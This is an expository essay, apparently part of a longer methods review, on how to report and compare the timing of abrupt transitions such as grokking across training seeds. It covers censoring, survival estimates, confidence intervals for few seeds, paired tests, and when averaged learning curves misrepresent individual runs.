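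It is risky to choose how much freedom to give a warp by how closely the aligned curves agree, because a freer warp can usually bring them closer. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* fitted five kinds of warp to the running speeds of mice, from a plain shift to a piecewise-linear warp with three bends. The freest one most often gave the smallest error, which would be expected even if the extra bends fitted only noise. The paper then applied the warps to neural activity, which had not been used in the fitting, so closer agreement there could not come from the fitting itself.

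The same design would suit training runs. A researcher could fit each run's warp to its loss and apply that warp to the run's other metrics. Sharing one warp preserves the order in which the metrics change, whereas warping each metric separately could make changes thousands of steps apart appear simultaneous.

Little published work applies time warping to neural-network training curves from different seeds. The closest example is *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which compares models of different sizes. It rescales each model's training time by the training length chosen for that size, subtracts an estimate of the loss that no amount of training could remove, and divides the remaining loss by its final value. The rescaled curves nearly coincide, so the models make relative progress at nearly the same rate. On an image dataset,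 subtracting a value far from the estimated minimum loss destroyed this agreement.

This rescales smooth curves by a single time factor for each model size, so it does not test whether a warp can recover abrupt transitions that differ between seeds. Until someone tests that, researchers who warp training runs should check the procedure on artificial runs with known transition times and widths.

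## How should the spread of transition times be reported?

Aligning or warping curves removes the differences in timing between runs, so a paper that does either has to report the transition times separately. With ten runs, listing all ten times is enough. Larger experiments need summaries, but several common summaries are misleading when some runs end before their transition or when there are only a few seeds.

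### A minimum report

Readers can calculate most summaries of T for themselves if a paper gives:

- the rule for dating T, including the metric and the threshold
- the value of T for every run, listed by seed
- the number of runs that never changed
- the length of training
- the checkpoint spacing.

If training in the invented example had stopped at step 5,000, the report could read: "We trained ten runs for 5,000 steps each and tested accuracy every 100 steps. We defined T as the step of the first test with accuracy at or above 0.5. Eight runs reached this threshold, at steps 2,000, 2,400, 2,700, 3,000, 3,300, 3,700, 4,200 and 4,900. The other two had not reached it by the end of training."

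The dating rule also has to specify which runs count as having changed. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) dates grokking to the first logged step with a test accuracy of at least 95%, but its statistical tests include only runs that also end at 95% or above. The same requirement would exclude seven of Hampton and colleagues' 50 two-layer runs, all of which crossed 95% at some point.

If researchers select runs before analysing them, readers need to know how many runs there were originally. For one task, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 seeds, of which 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 0.95 and 105 met all the criteria for inclusion. They analysed the first 30 of these in order of seed number, which prevented them from picking convenient runs. For another task, 24 of 508 runs qualified, partly because the criteria excluded runs whose accuracy dipped on its way up. The uniform-looking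 curves in their figures therefore represent a minority of seeds.

Changing the threshold may affect the number of successful runs more than their timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* counts 301 runs as grokked at a threshold of 85% and 287 at 99%. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowered the success rate from 90% to 70% at one level of weight decay. The success rate still peaked at that level and fell to zero at a higher one, so the study's conclusion about weight decay did not depend on the threshold.

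Sahasrabudhe applied the same check to the finding that waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of training examples raised to the power of 1.2. Moving the threshold from 30% to 70% of the plateau's height changed the fitted power only from 1.22 to 1.12. Repeating an analysis at two or three thresholds takes almost no extra work because it requires no further training.

### Median, quartiles and the cumulative plot

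The median of the ten invented times is 3,500 steps. The interquartile range is 2,700 to 4,900, so the middle half of the runs changed within about 2,200 steps of one another. Some software packages define quartiles differently and would give 2,775 to 4,725. The median and interquartile range describe a typical run better than the mean of 4,100.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 50% for the invented runs. It allows comparisons between tasks that take very different numbers of steps, but it depends on where the count begins. If every run memorized its training examples at step 1,000 and the researcher counted from there, the standard deviation would stay the same, but the mean would fall to 3,100 steps and the coefficient would rise to 66%.

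The coefficient of variation also shows how accurately anyone could predict T from the training settings. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy. Its average error was 17.7% on 26 runs not used to calibrate it. The delay varied by about 20% between seeds with identical settings, so a formula based on the settings alone could hardly do much better.

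A cumulative plot shows the whole distribution of transition times by plotting the share of runs that have changed by each step. When each run's accuracy jumps from 0 to 1, this curve is the same as the averaged accuracy curve, but labeling the vertical axis "share of runs" makes its meaning clear. Hampton and colleagues plot the reverse, the share of runs not yet seen above 95% accuracy.

### Spread and standard error

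Papers often report a mean "±" a second number, which may be the standard deviation or the standard error. For the invented runs, the result would be 4,100 ± 2,040 with the standard deviation and 4,100 ± 650 with the standard error. Only the standard deviation measures how much the runs differ.

Sahasrabudhe reports a waiting time of 10,867 ± 3,349 steps for a network trained on 36,000 examples, and states that 3,349 is the standard deviation over three seeds. The standard error is 3,349 / √3, or about 1,930 steps. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 4.303 standard errors either way, from about 2,500 to 19,200 steps. Waiting times therefore differ by thousands of steps between seeds, and the average is still very uncertain.

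That result comes from a table of nine conditions whose coefficients of variation range from 22% to 71%, with a median of 31%. The table includes only conditions in which all three seeds converged within 50,000 steps. One excluded condition had a waiting time of 68,350 steps, so the table probably understates how long and variable waiting times can be.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* gives the smaller coefficients of variation for grokking mentioned earlier, with a median of 8% and a maximum of 18% over five seeds. But its table includes a configuration with a coefficient of 68%, where four of five runs grokked, at a mean of 350 steps with a standard deviation of 238. In another row, all five runs grokked at step 300, so the standard deviation is zero, but this may only be because the tests were too far apart to detect any differences.

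### Runs that end before they change

If training in the invented example stops at step 5,000, the mean T of the eight runs that have changed is 3,275, 20% below the true mean. Leaving out the slowest runs also halves the apparent spread.

| Summary | All ten runs, trained until they change | The eight that change by step 5,000 | All ten, with two censored at step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,100 | 3,275 | At least 3,620 |
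| Median | 3,500 | 3,150 | 3,500 |
| Interquartile range | 2,700 to 4,900 | 2,550 to 3,950 | 2,700 to 4,900 |
| Standard deviation | 2,040 | 960 | Unknown |

The median is unaffected only if the censored runs stay in the ranking. They go last because each would have changed after step 5,000, so the two middle runs are still those that changed at steps 3,300 and 3,700. If more than half the runs are censored, the median is unknown too, and we can report only that it exceeds the length of training.

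When all censored runs end at the same step, the share of runs still unchanged is a simple count. When they end at different steps, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which comes from medical statistics. Kibisi, Abawonse and Woukeng (2026), in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm*, give the usual formula. The estimated probability that a run is still unchanged after step t is

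S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), taken over all steps tⱼ ≤ t at which some run changes.

Here dⱼ is the number of runs that change at step tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still training and unchanged just before it. Each factor is the share of those nⱼ runs that do not change at that step.

Suppose that, besides the stop at step 5,000, a machine failure at step 2,500 ends the run that would have jumped at step 4,200.

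| Step | Unchanged runs still training | Runs that change | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 2,400 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.800 |
| 2,700 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.686 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.571 |
| 3,300 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.457 |
| 3,700 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.343 |
| 4,900 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.229 |

The number of runs falls from nine to seven between the second and third rows because one changed and one was lost. The lost run counts as unchanged up to step 2,500 and then leaves the calculation. Each of the seven remaining runs then counts for 0.114 of the total instead of 0.1. The estimated median is 3,300, the first step at which S(t) is 0.5 or less. The estimated share still unchanged at step 5,000 is 0.229. It would be 0.2 if no run had been lost, and 0.3 if the lost run were counted as unchanged until step 5,000.

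The estimate assumes that when a run ends is unrelated to when it would have changed. This is usually true if runs end because of a machine failure or a fixed training length, but not if they are stopped because they look unpromising. Some runs also diverge, meaning that their weights grow out of control, as 28 of 384 did in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. Treating these runs as censored would imply that they would later have changed like the others, so it is better to report their number separately.

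A fitted distribution can use censored runs as well. The method in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) adds up

log f(Tᵢ) for each run that changed, and log S(Lᵢ) for each censored run of length Lᵢ,

where f is the assumed probability density of T and S(L) is the probability that T exceeds L. The best parameters are those that make the total largest. Without the second kind of term, the fit describes only runs that were fast enough to change in time.

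Suppose a run has the same small chance of changing at every step. The best estimate of the mean is then the total number of steps spent waiting to change, across all runs, divided by the number of changes. In the example stopped at step 5,000 without a machine failure, this is 36,200 / 8 = 4,525 steps. This estimate is closer to 4,100 than the mean of 3,275 from the eight runs that changed, but the assumption fits poorly here because no run changed before step 2,000. Any such estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond the end of training, where there are no observations.

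*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits a Weibull distribution to 356 runs, 59 of them censored. The fitted hazard rises, so a run that has not yet grokked becomes more likely to do so the longer it trains. The paper interprets this as a network speeding up once its transition has begun. But the hazard only describes when runs change, so a rising hazard is equally compatible with jumps that take one step and jumps that take thousands.

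The restricted mean requires no assumptions about what happens after training ends. It is the average of min(T, L), where L is the length of training, so each censored run counts as L. For the invented runs stopped at step 5,000, it is 3,620. Hampton and colleagues report it beside the mean of the successful runs. Eight of their 25 one-layer baseline runs crossed 95% within 50,000 epochs, at an average of 37,350 epochs. The restricted mean over all 25 was 45,952 epochs. That figure would rise with longer training, so a restricted mean should always be reported with its limit.

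*Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (Li, 2026) uses restricted means for a related quantity, the number of updates before a network's weights leave a region around their starting point. Li followed each network for 1,000 updates and does not claim to have measured the full mean, which would require a limit on how much longer the networks still inside the region could take to leave.

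### Success rates and runs that would never change

The share of runs that changed is an estimate too. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 runs extends from 0.49 to 0.94. The simpler formula p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0.55 to 1.05, which includes impossible values. For 10 successes in 10 runs, the simpler interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval extends from 0.72 to 1. For three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval extends from 0.44 to 1, so the result is compatible with a setting that fails half the time.

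The interval of 0.49 to 0.94 applies only to the probability of changing within 5,000 steps. The probability of ever changing could be 1, since all ten invented runs would have changed by step 8,800. When training ends, a run that would never change looks the same as one that was stopped too early, and an averaged curve that levels off below the top has the same ambiguity. A long flat stretch at the end of the cumulative plot suggests that the remaining runs are stuck but does not prove it, since the plot for the invented runs is flat for 2,800 steps before the last one changes.

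If a run has not changed by the end of training, training it for longer can show that it was only slow, provided it does eventually change. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, trained image classifiers on pictures containing two digits and two items of clothing. The network had to name one item if the digits matched and the other if they didn't. Networks first learned to recognize clothing but picked an item at random. Many then spent hundreds of epochs on a plateau before suddenly learning to compare the digits. In a test across seeds and learning-rate schedules, only 4 of 36 standard transformers learned the comparison. When Hoffmann and colleagues extended training to 3,000 epochs, all four seeds learned it under every schedule, so the apparent failures had been slow runs.

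Sahasrabudhe gives an example of the opposite case, in which two-layer linear networks stayed on the plateau for all 30,000 steps of training. More training would not have helped, because a linear network cannot combine the two parts of the input in the way the task requires, but the flat curve alone could not have established this.

Hoffmann and colleagues report the rate and the timing separately. The Eureka-ratio is the share of seeds that exceed a validation accuracy of 70%, which a network cannot reach without comparing the digits. The average Eureka-epoch is the mean epoch of the jump among successful runs. They warn that readers must consider the two together, and their results on a harder version of the task show why. One variant of the attention mechanism succeeded with three of four seeds, at epoch 228 on average. The same variant with a different temperature (a setting that controls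 how concentrated attention is) succeeded with one of four, at epoch 20. By timing alone, the second version would look eleven times faster, although it succeeded less often.

*Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) timed when networks crossed a threshold in a second stage of training. It averages the crossing times of only the runs that crossed, but always reports the fraction that did not. This is adequate for describing one setting but less suited to comparing settings with different success rates, because the averages then describe differently selected groups of seeds.

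### What three to five seeds can support

With few seeds, the spread is even more uncertain than the mean. If transition times are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value with three runs, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. Sahasrabudhe's standard deviation of 3,349 steps, from three runs, is therefore compatible with a true value between about 1,700 and 21,000. A coefficient of variation of 18% from five seeds is compatible with a true value between about 11% and 52%.

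The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. A computer randomly draws n runs from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

With three runs, the bootstrap can draw only ten different sets. One draw in 27 (3.7%) contains the earliest run three times, and another one in 27 contains the latest run three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the mean or the median is just the range from the earliest run to the latest. That range misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time. Li, who had three or four independently trained networks per comparison, calls the bootstrap ranges descriptive and does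 not treat them as confidence intervals. Li also ran 32 continuations from each trained network, but these cannot replace further seeds, because all 32 start from the same weights.

A better interval for the median is based on ranks and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The range from the earliest to the latest of n runs contains the true median with probability 1 − 2/2ⁿ, which is 75% for three runs and 94% for five. With ten runs, the range from the second to the ninth contains it with 98% probability. For the invented runs, that range is 2,400 to 6,000 steps. If training had stopped at step 5,000, the lower end would still be 2,400, and the upper end would be "later than 5,000". With three to five seeds, printing every T without an error bar is usually most informative.

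### Comparing two settings

Researchers can compare two settings by training both with the same seeds and measuring the difference within each pair. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, paired runs share their starting weights, batch order and data split. In earlier comparisons without pairing, changing the number of CPU threads apparently lowered the success rate from 95% to 55%, and training on a GPU instead of a CPU apparently lowered it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared in the paired experiments.

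McNemar's test suits paired successes and failures because it uses only the seeds whose outcome changed. In the earlier comparison of one thread with four, 49 seeds changed their outcome, and 28 of them succeeded only with four threads. If the thread count did not affect the success rate, each of these seeds would be equally likely to succeed with either count, and a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates ran from 6.9 percentage points in favour of four threads to 2.2 in favour of one. In the comparison of the two kinds of processor, 86 of 100 seeds grokked on one and 85 on the other, although 19 seeds changed their outcome.

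At thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, between 8 and 23 of the 100 seeds had an outcome that depended on the processor, but the test was not significant at any threshold.

A third effect vanished when the amount of training data changed. A task had looked too hard because none of ten seeds grokked on it when the network trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but the network learned it almost perfectly with 40%. The study describes this as another confusion caused by seeds, but the original failure was real, and pairing does not explain why it disappeared.

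Pairing makes a comparison of transition times more precise only if seeds that are late in one setting are also late in the other. If the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂ and the times have a correlation of r, the differences have a variance of

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂.

In the two-layer comparison by Hampton and colleagues, the standard deviations were 5,303 and 950 epochs, and the standard deviation of the paired differences was 5,307. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.09, so pairing removed almost none of the variation. This is less surprising given that a change in rounding alone can determine whether a network groks.

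The same comparison shows that 25 runs may provide fewer than 25 independent observations. Hampton and colleagues combined five divisions of the data with five model seeds. Treating the 25 differences as independent would give a 95% interval of about 14,600 to 19,000 epochs for the mean advantage of the modified network. Their bootstrap, which accounts for both factors, gives a wider interval of 13,552 to 19,936.

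For unpaired runs, some of them censored, the usual comparison is the log-rank test. At each step where a run changes, the test calculates how many changes to expect in setting 1 if both settings had the same distribution of T:

eⱼ = dⱼ · n₁ⱼ / nⱼ,

where n₁ⱼ is the number of unchanged runs still training in setting 1. It adds up the differences between observed and expected changes, squares the total and divides by its variance. Kibisi and colleagues give the variance at each step as n₁ⱼn₂ⱼdⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ) / (nⱼ²(nⱼ − 1)). If the settings do not differ, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

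If a new setting halves every transition time in the invented example and all runs stop at step 5,000, the original setting has 8 changes against an expected 12.9. The statistic is 7.4 and the p-value is about 0.007, so ten runs per setting are enough to detect an effect of this size. Three runs per setting would not be enough, because six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every run in one setting changed before every run in the other, an exact two-sided p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

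The log-rank test can miss a difference in spread. An earlier example halved the spread of the ten transition times by moving each one halfway towards the mean of 4,100. When all runs are trained until they change, the original setting has 10 changes, compared with 10.03 expected if the settings did not differ, and the p-value is 0.99. The original setting has more early changes and more late ones, and these two differences cancel in the test. A researcher who reported only the test would conclude that the settings do not differ in timing, but a plot of both cumulative curves would show them crossing.

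## When is the plain average the right curve to report?

When each run's accuracy jumps from 0 to 1, the average accuracy at a given step is the fraction of runs that have jumped by then. The averaged accuracy curve is therefore the same as the cumulative curve of jump times, and shows the same crossings. This makes the plain mean a good answer to questions about many runs at one step. It can also represent a single run if all runs change at nearly the same time, or if their curves belong to a family that keeps its form under averaging.

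### What to expect from a new run

Suppose a researcher plans to train one more network with a new seed and stop at step t. The mean accuracy of the earlier runs at that step, m(t), estimates the new network's expected accuracy. This works for curves of any shape, because the expected accuracy at a step depends only on the runs' accuracies at that step. In *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, the average of the 100 simulated learners starts to rise at the first trial, although almost none of the individual learners start improving then. The average still gives the expected score for another learner at any trial.

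At step 5,000 of the invented example, m(t) is 0.8. A new run stopped there has about an 80% chance of having changed, with an accuracy of 1, and a 20% chance of still being at 0, so its accuracy will not be 0.8.

That probability is enough to plan a training budget. If k runs each stop at step t, the chance that at least one of them has changed is

1 − (1 − m(t))ᵏ.

With 6,000 training steps in total, a single run has a 90% chance of success. Splitting the steps into two runs of 3,000 gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and splitting them into three runs of 2,000 gives a 27% chance. Restarting with a new seed is a poor strategy here because no run changes before step 2,000.

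For a run already under way, the researcher has to take into account that it hasn't changed yet. If it is unchanged at step t₁, the chance that it will change by step t₂ is

(m(t₂) − m(t₁)) / (1 − m(t₁)).

A run still at 0 at step 5,000 has a 50% chance of changing by step 6,000, although the mean curve stands at 0.9 there. (With ten runs, this estimate rests on only two of them.)

The mean is also the right curve to use when choosing between settings for a fixed length of training. In the earlier example, where a new setting halved the timing spread, the averaged curves correctly show which setting to use, even though they falsely suggest sharper learning. For runs shorter than 3,900 steps, the original setting is at least as likely to have succeeded, and for longer runs the new one is.

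Mean accuracy is less useful when a network must reach some minimum accuracy to be worth using. The researcher then needs the share of runs above that minimum, which equals the mean only when every run is at 0 or 1. The two-layer comparison by Hampton and colleagues showed that two settings can have almost the same mean but differ in that share.

### Testing how much the mean is broadened

By the width formula derived earlier, a transition in the mean is wider than in a single run by a factor of

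√(1 + (σ/w)²).

| σ/w | Width of the mean's transition relative to a single run's |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 |
| 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 |
| 20 | 20.02 |

A workable rule is to find the step at which each run transitions, calculate σ, and present the mean as a typical run only if σ is at most a third of w. The mean's transition is then about 5% too wide, which is too small a difference to notice on a plot.

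In this formula, w is the standard deviation of the slope, which is shorter than the visible duration of the change. A rise at a constant rate lasts about 3.5w, so σ should be at most about a tenth of that duration. If the slope is bell-shaped, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.6w.

The rule is demanding. For the nine grokking runs with a timing spread of 361 steps, the mean would pass only if w were at least 1,083 steps. Each run would then take about 2,800 steps to go from 10% to 90%, which is more than 80% of the mean transition time of 3,398 steps, and few people would call such a change abrupt.

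The rule applies to the runs in the plot, whose spread can be calculated once the step at which each run changes is known. Runs with other seeds may be more spread out. With five runs, the true σ can be up to 2.9 times the observed one, so even when the observed ratio is one third, the change in the average over many seeds could be as much as 39% too wide.

### Stages that recur in every seed

Averaging looks safe for one of the two small transformers that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and less safe for the other. One transformer had about 3 million parameters and predicted the next token of ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the next output from the earlier pairs.

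Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, λ. For a given setting of the weights, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They estimated λ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the estimate levelled off.

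Both networks went through five stages. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which (until step 900), then common longer sequences (until step 6,500). Next it formed heads that attend to the previous token (until step 8,500), and then the induction heads that rely on them (until step 17,000). By step 1,000, the regression network had learned to predict without using the earlier pairs, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it became less reliable on unusually large inputs.

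Hoogland and colleagues then repeated the training with five seeds for each network. The regression network went through all five stages with every seed, with "remarkably little variance". The language model also went through its first four stages with every seed, but in three of the five runs its last stage split into further stages. An average of those five runs would show a faint extra plateau late in training, although two of the runs had no such plateau and the other three had a more pronounced one. The split may not be real, because estimates of λ are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from it.

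The stages also differ greatly in length, so a timing spread that is harmless in one could be serious in another. If λ changed at a constant rate within each stage, a σ of about 3,750 steps would make the regression network's 39,000-step second stage 5% too wide in the mean. For the language model's 2,000-step third stage, a σ of about 190 steps would have the same effect. Reporting a standard deviation for each boundary would therefore be more useful than saying generally that the seeds agree.

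### Curves that keep their form

For gradual curves, the choice of formula matters more than timing. Erdfelder and colleagues call a law aggregation invariant if the average over individuals follows the same type of formula as each individual. Their example is Sternberg's law of memory search, in which the time a person needs to recognize an item rises linearly with the number of items held in memory.

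Under Estes's rule, a formula is safe to average if each parameter stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable, and unsafe otherwise. Some formulas that break the rule as written can be rearranged to satisfy it, and their parameters then average differently.

| Curve of run i | Mean over runs | Same form? |
|---|---|---|
| aᵢ + bᵢt | Straight line with the average a and b | Yes |
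| aᵢ log t | Logarithmic curve with the average a | Yes |
| log(bᵢt) | log(Bt), where B is the geometric mean of the bᵢ | Yes, but B is not the ordinary average |
| aᵢe^(−kt), with the same k in every run | Exponential with the average a | Yes |
| e^(−μᵢt), with different μᵢ | Often close to a power function | No |
| Jump at step Tᵢ | Cumulative distribution of T | No |

The fifth row explains how the false power law of practice described earlier can arise. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, assume that each learner's error rate falls exponentially, as e^(−μt), and that the learning rate μ differs between learners according to a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b. Averaging over all learners gives

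∫ e^(−μt) f(μ) dμ = (1 + bt)^(−a),

which is a power function of 1 + bt. With a = b = 1, the average learning rate is 1 and the mean error rate is 1/(1 + t). It falls to 0.5 at t = 1 and to 0.1 at t = 9, and takes until t = 99 to reach 0.01. A learner with exactly the average rate would have an error rate of about 0.0001 at t = 9. The mean falls ever more slowly because the fast learners soon have almost no errors left to lose, so the slow ones increasingly determine it. A reader would conclude that practice brings diminishing returns, although every learner keeps removing the same fraction of the remaining errors per unit of time.

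Murre and Chessa show that only a gamma distribution gives exactly this result, and that the mean stays exponential only if all learning rates are identical. Other distributions come close. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and b, the mean is (1 − e^(−bt)) / (bt), which soon becomes indistinguishable from 1/(bt). The right half of a normal distribution also leads to a curve proportional to 1/t. We can therefore infer little from the late part of an averaged curve about how the individual rates are distributed.

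The effect appears even in small groups. Murre and Chessa simulated learners with exponential curves over 20 learning episodes and fitted both formulas to the average. A power function fit better once there were more than a few learners. They also cite simulations by Brown and Heathcote (2003) in which greater variation in learning rates made a false power law more likely.

Averaging over blocks of successive trials within one learner's curve is much less harmful. For a block of length B that starts at time t, the average of e^(−μt) is

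e^(−μt) · (1 − e^(−μB)) / (μB).

Averaging a run's loss over consecutive blocks of 100 steps preserves an exponential decline and its rate, because each block's average is the loss at the start of the block times a factor that is the same for every block. Averaging 100 seeds with different rates does not preserve the exponential shape. However, block averaging widens any jump that is shorter than a block.

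The effect can also occur within a single run. Murre and Chessa point out that one student's curve can look like a power function if it averages over items that the student learns at different rates. A network's loss averages over many test examples, so it could follow a power function even if the loss on each example fell exponentially.

Murre (2023), in *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape*, extends the analysis to individuals who follow a power function. Their average tends towards a log-power function, which falls more slowly than a power function. Because t^(−μ) = e^(−μ log t), the gamma calculation applies with log t in place of t and gives (1 + b log t)^(−a).

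Geometric averaging avoids the problem for pure exponentials and power functions, because their logarithms satisfy Estes's rule. Murre also discusses its limits, including one that matters when a training loss levels off above zero. The logarithm of c + e^(−μt) can't be separated into the terms the rule requires, so the geometric mean of these curves, like their plain average, has a different form from the individual curves.

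The mean is still valid as a forecast. In the example with a = b = 1, a new learner's expected error rate at time t is exactly 1/(1 + t), even though no learner follows that curve.

### Smooth averages across model sizes

Zhao and colleagues treat a smooth mean as closer to the truth than an abrupt jump, which seems at first to contradict the case against averaging. They study emergence, the sudden improvement of language models on some tasks as the models get larger. Some researchers believe a capability appears once a model has enough capacity for it. Others attribute the jumps to scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues propose that the probability of learning the task changes gradually with size, and that researchers see a jump because they train only one or a few models at each size.

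In the addition experiment described earlier (200 seeds at each model size, trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40), the accuracies at many sizes formed a low cluster and a high cluster. As width or depth increased, the most common accuracy (the mode) jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while the mean rose more smoothly. The paper calls the jump "an artifact of bimodality", meaning that it results from the distribution having two peaks.

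The arithmetic for jumps between sizes is the same as for jumps over time. If a fraction p of the runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is p, while the mode is 0 when p is below ½ and 1 when p is above ½. If p rises from 0.45 to 0.55 between two sizes, the mean rises by 0.1 and the mode rises by 1.

With one run per size, the curve can take almost any shape. If p is 0.4 at one size and 0.6 at the next, a researcher with one run at each has a 36% chance of seeing a breakthrough, 16% of seeing a collapse and 48% of seeing no change. Zhao and colleagues note that using the same seed number at both sizes doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. On their counting task, one seed number gave a curve that jumped and another gave a curve that was almost straight.

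Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously as the network improves, so the clusters are not just a product of strict scoring. They also found two clusters in larger models. They randomly reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near 0. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0 and another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times the size, consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

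Zhao and colleagues also found that probabilities sometimes change abruptly. On the addition task, the share of successful runs rose sharply between two and three layers, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. In another experiment, they trained networks to turn statements into questions and varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, the mean accuracy itself jumped from near 0 to about 80%.

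The contradiction is only apparent, because the two plots have different horizontal axes. A plot against training steps follows each run over time, so a gradual mean can misrepresent how individual runs changed. On a plot against model size, each point comes from a different set of networks, so there is no individual history to misrepresent. The claim that p rises smoothly is about the population of runs at each size, and the mean is the right summary of that population.

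Both kinds of change can occur in the same experiment. Suppose the runs at one model size have the invented transition times, and the runs at three larger sizes change at 90%, 80% and 70% of those times, respectively. If all training stops at step 3,500, the share of runs that have changed is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, from the smallest model to the largest. The probability of success rises steadily with model size, even though each run still jumps from 0 to 1.

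In this example, every failure is a run that stopped too early. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models for up to 30,000 steps, until they converged on numbers of the training lengths. A network can converge on those lengths long before it handles longer numbers, so some runs in the low cluster might have moved to the high one with more training. Plotting the share of successful runs against both size and step would show how much of the effect of size is a difference in timing.
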